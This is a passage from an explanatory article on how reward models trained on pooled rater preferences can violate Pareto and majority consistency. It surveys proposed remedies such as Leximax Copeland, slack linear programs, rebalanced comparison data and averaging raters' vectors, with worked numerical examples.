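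An explicit limit on the length of θ can have the same effect with a single rater. Suppose the rater's vector is (0.5, 1) and the outputs are *a* at (1, 0), *b* at (0, 0) and *c* at (−0.1, 0.1), so the rater ranks them *acb*. If θ must have length 1, the best fit is about (1.00, 0.05), which separates *a* from the other two nearly as far as possible but ranks *b* above *c*. Developers often use regularisation, which also keeps parameters small, so a reward model can reverse a consistent preference even when raters don't disagree.

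### Majority results are not enough

Ge and colleagues show that training only on the majority's choice for each pair restores pairwise majority consistency in the linear model, provided that the loss never decreases and falls below ℓ(0) somewhere. This training doesn't restore Pareto, and they prove that no rule can satisfy Pareto if it uses only the majority results and must return a feasible ranking.

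The counterexample has nine outputs and four features. Four "plus" outputs each have a 1 in a different feature and 0 elsewhere, and four "minus" outputs have −1 in place of the 1. The ninth output, *m*, has 1/5 in every feature and beats every other output by majority. No linear reward can rank *m* first, because *m*'s reward is one fifth of the sum of the four weights in θ, which is at most four fifths of the largest weight in absolute value, and one of the other outputs has a reward equal to that largest absolute value.

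The rule must therefore rank some other output above *m*. Ge and colleagues construct four sets of rankings, one for each plus output, all with the same majority results. In each set, five raters each rank a plus output first and *m* second, but none of them ranks that set's own plus output first, so all five prefer *m* to it. If the rule ranks a plus output above *m*, it violates Pareto on the set for that output. If it ranks a minus output above *m*, it violates Pareto on all four sets.

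Output *m* is a good compromise, since everyone ranks it second, but its features lie between those of the other outputs. Maximising a linear reward always favours the extremes over an output in the middle, even when that reward is the mean of the raters' rewards.

### Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto

Ge and colleagues designed a rule that satisfies both axioms. Ranking outputs by Copeland score (the number of majorities each one wins) may not be feasible, so the rule fills one position at a time:

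1. It considers only rankings that respect every unanimous preference.
2. In first place, it puts the output with the highest Copeland score that some such feasible ranking puts first.
3. It fills each later position in the same way, keeping the earlier ones fixed.

At least one ranking always qualifies, because each rater's own ranking is feasible by assumption and respects every unanimous preference. If the Copeland ranking is feasible, the rule returns it, so the rule satisfies pairwise majority consistency. The rule also ranks an output first if most raters rank it first, and moving the winner up in a rater's ranking never makes it lose.

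To test whether an output can take the next position, a computer solves a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem with efficient solution methods. It searches for a θ that gives the higher output in each required pair a reward at least 1 greater than the lower one's. The number of programs grows with the square of the number of outputs, so 2,000 outputs could require about two million. Developers don't need complete rankings to apply the rule, but they do need to know which preferences are unanimous and which output the majority prefers in each pair. They would have to estimate both from samples.

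The rule also violates a form of reinforcement, because it can give two groups the same ranking separately but a different one when they are combined. Ge and colleagues also consider Kemeny's rule, restricted to feasible rankings. It satisfies this form of reinforcement but violates Pareto, and requiring it to respect unanimous preferences makes it violate reinforcement.

Leximax Copeland also returns only a ranking, so a developer training with a KL penalty would still need another way to set the sizes of the reward gaps.

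### Fewer violations with one linear program

Ge and colleagues' rule has no reward to return if no linear reward respects all unanimous preferences, which can happen when raters' rewards aren't linear in the chosen features. Nasipuri and colleagues address this case by adding a separate correction, called slack, to each output's reward, so that output *c* has reward $\theta \cdot x_c + s_c$. A single linear program then finds the smallest total slack for which every unanimous preference and every majority preference holds by at least a fixed margin. If the majority preferences form cycles, the method first drops enough of them to break the cycles.

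The corrected rewards satisfy both axioms for any data. But slack exists only for outputs in the dataset, so a developer must score new text with θ alone, which has no such guarantee. In one of their examples, a single rater ranks four outputs that have one feature. Minimising slack gives a θ that reverses four of the six preferences, although −θ would reverse only two. Their second program therefore adds a penalty for every preference that θ alone does not satisfy by the margin.

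Both programs were tested on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups to discuss. The test used 500 questions, each with four statements ranked by five people, and a frozen text encoder with 768 features. The table shows the share of preferences that θ alone reversed.

| Method | All pairs | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
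| Linear Bradley-Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% | 2,979 s |
| Least slack | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% | 309 s |
| Least slack plus penalty | **1.39%** | **0.44%** | **1.72%** | 722 s |

Six pairs per question give up to 3,000 preferences, so the overall rates correspond to roughly 525 reversals for Bradley-Terry and 42 for the best method. The percentages imply that about a quarter of the pairs were unanimous, so Bradley-Terry reversed about 17 unanimous preferences and the best method about three. Most of the improvement comes from reversing fewer majority preferences that weren't unanimous, and utilitarians don't think a rule should always follow those.

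The comparison also favours the new methods because it counts violations on the same pairs used for fitting. The four statements for each question give three independent feature differences, or 1,500 in total, and θ has 768 fitted entries. A model with that many parameters can match many preferences without learning anything that applies to new statements. A test on new questions would show whether the advantage holds beyond the fitted data.

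Agreement among five people is also weaker evidence than agreement in a whole population. If 60% of a population prefers one statement, five randomly chosen people will all prefer it 8% of the time and all prefer the other 1% of the time. The wider population may therefore not share some of the reversed "unanimous" preferences.

### Comparisons that restore Pareto

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* keeps the ordinary training method and changes the data. In the linear model, a rater's preference between two outputs depends only on the direction of the difference between their feature vectors. The length of that difference affects how much the comparison influences the fit. The paper proves that a linear reward satisfies Pareto under these conditions:

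- comparisons cover all directions in feature space uniformly;
- all the differences have the same length;
- the loss is convex, never decreasing, bounded below and has a positive slope at zero;
- at least two raters' vectors point in different directions.

The guarantee extends to pairs of outputs that aren't in the training data. Because the data is symmetric, each rater's loss for a θ of fixed length depends only on the angle between θ and that rater's vector, and it falls as the angle shrinks. Suppose all raters prefer outputs that lie further in some direction *x*, but θ ranks those outputs lower. Turning θ towards *x* can bring it closer to every rater's vector at once. This lowers every rater's loss, so θ wasn't the best fit.

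Both data conditions matter. The paper shows that Pareto can fail with uniform directions if the lengths differ. Developers can equalise the lengths by dividing each feature difference by its length before computing the loss. In the example with six outputs, this changes the fitted θ from (0.42, 0.09) to about (0.3, 1.1), which ranks *c*′ above *c* as every rater does. Uniform directions are much harder to achieve, since no finite dataset covers every direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. The paper suggests giving more weight to comparisons in rare directions or collecting more of them, but does not establish how much data would be enough.

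Pairwise majority consistency fails even under these ideal conditions if the loss is also strictly convex, but this failure may not matter much. If 51% of raters have one vector and 49% have another, the axiom requires the fitted reward to rank every pair as the 51% do. If 2% of raters switched from the first vector to the second, the fitted reward would have to rank every pair as the other group does. The paper points out that a developer may prefer a compromise between the two vectors.

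### What a pooled fit optimises

Satisfying Pareto doesn't determine how well a pooled fit serves the raters overall. Wojtowicz and colleagues compare two conditions, stationarity and utilitarian efficiency. Stationarity holds when no small change to the fitted θ would lower the training loss. Utilitarian efficiency requires that no reweighting of the raters and comparisons in the training data would raise the mean reward.

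Suppose three raters compare outputs *a* and *b*. Rater 1's reward for *a* is 5 higher than for *b*, and each of the other two raters' rewards for *a* is 2 lower than for *b*. The mean reward is 1/3 higher for *a*. If the raters choose with Bradley-Terry probabilities, they pick *a* 99%, 12% and 12% of the time. The average is 41%, so a reward model fitted to their pooled choices scores *a* 0.36 lower than *b*.

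The last column shows how fast the mean reward would change if the developer gave slightly more weight to one rater's comparisons, assuming the trained model also chooses between the outputs with Bradley-Terry probabilities.

| Rater | Reward gap, *a* minus *b* | Probability of choosing *a* | Effect of more weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 99.3% | +0.194 |
| 2 | −2 | 11.9% | −0.097 |
| 3 | −2 | 11.9% | −0.097 |

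The effects add up to zero. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that stationarity guarantees an average effect of zero over the training data. Utilitarian efficiency requires the effect to be zero for every rater and comparison in the training data. This requirement isn't met here, since moving weight from raters 2 and 3 to rater 1 would raise the mean reward.

Stationarity also means that, if people ask the trained model the same kinds of question that appeared in training, the pooled fit gives each rater the same expected reward as drawing a rater at random for each question and following that rater's choice. In the example, both methods choose *a* 41% of the time. The equality holds for the total over all questions, but not for each one. In the example with six outputs, a randomly drawn rater would always choose *c*′ over *c*, whereas the fitted model chooses *c* slightly more often.

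Weighting the raters differently could make the pooled fit match the mean. Rater 1 would need 53% of the weight instead of 33%, and in general the right weights differ from one comparison to the next. A developer who knows each rater's rewards well enough to calculate these weights could average the rewards instead.

### Averaging the raters' vectors

In the linear model, the mean of the raters' rewards is itself a linear reward:

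$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \theta_i \cdot x_c = \bar\theta \cdot x_c, \qquad \text{where } \bar\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\theta_i.$$

Averaging therefore always gives a feasible ranking. It also keeps the mean's guarantee of Pareto, whichever outputs the developer compared. For the six outputs, the average of (1, 4), (1, 4) and (−1, 0) is about (0.33, 2.67), which gives *c*′ a reward of 0.1 and *c* a reward of 0.

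Because the mean depends on the raters' units, multiplying the minority's vector by ten would move *a* from first place to last, but *c*′ would still rank above *c*.

The minimum has no such linear form. Suppose there are two features, each equal to one rater's reward. The minimum ranks (0.4, 0.4) above both (1, 0) and (0, 1). For a linear reward to do the same, θ₁ + θ₂ must be negative, but then it ranks (0.5, 0.5) below (0.4, 0.4), even though both raters prefer (0.5, 0.5). A developer who wants to use the minimum must keep the raters' rewards separate and take the minimum for each output.

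A weighted mean can still protect badly off raters to some extent. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that maximising the mean reward while keeping each rater above a minimum amounts to maximising a weighted mean that gives extra weight to the raters the minimum protects. These weights are the same for all outputs, so the weighted mean also satisfies Pareto.

The guarantee applies to the raters' true vectors, but developers have only estimates. As the single-rater example showed, a limit on parameter size can make an estimate reverse even a consistent preference. If the estimates rank a pair wrongly for enough raters, the average of those estimates will also rank it wrongly.

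### From linear models to neural networks

A typical neural reward model ends in a linear layer, which computes the reward from the network's internal representation of the text. If developers freeze the rest of the network and train only this layer, Ge and colleagues' theorem applies directly, with the representation as the features. If they train the whole network, the features change during training, and the network could learn to separate *c* from *c*′. Wojtowicz and colleagues say their own guarantees are only approximate in that case.

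A more flexible reward model can still break Pareto. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* proves this for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least 2, if the size of their parameters is suitably limited. The failure can occur with only three raters and two features. The paper conjectures that the same holds for deeper networks and transformers, the type of network that language models use.

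These counterexamples get larger as the model becomes more flexible. The polynomial proof uses 8 outputs for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. The neural-network proof uses 27 outputs for width 2 and about 1.5 million for width 100. Smaller counterexamples may exist, but a fixed set of outputs that makes a small model violate Pareto need not do the same to a larger one. The theorems also don't establish how often violations occur with ordinary text. Bradley-Terry reversed 2.24% of unanimous preferences in the Habermas Machine data, which gives some idea of the rate, but only for a linear model with frozen features.

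Developers could measure how often a full reward model violates Pareto by collecting new pairs of answers on which a large group of raters agrees and counting how many the model reverses. Such pairs will be rare if the group is diverse, but they should be more common when the "raters" are a few written principles, as in Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model compares answers according to a list of rules. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* argues that Pareto matters most in this case, because a violation could mean that the answer with the higher reward is both less helpful and more toxic than the alternative.
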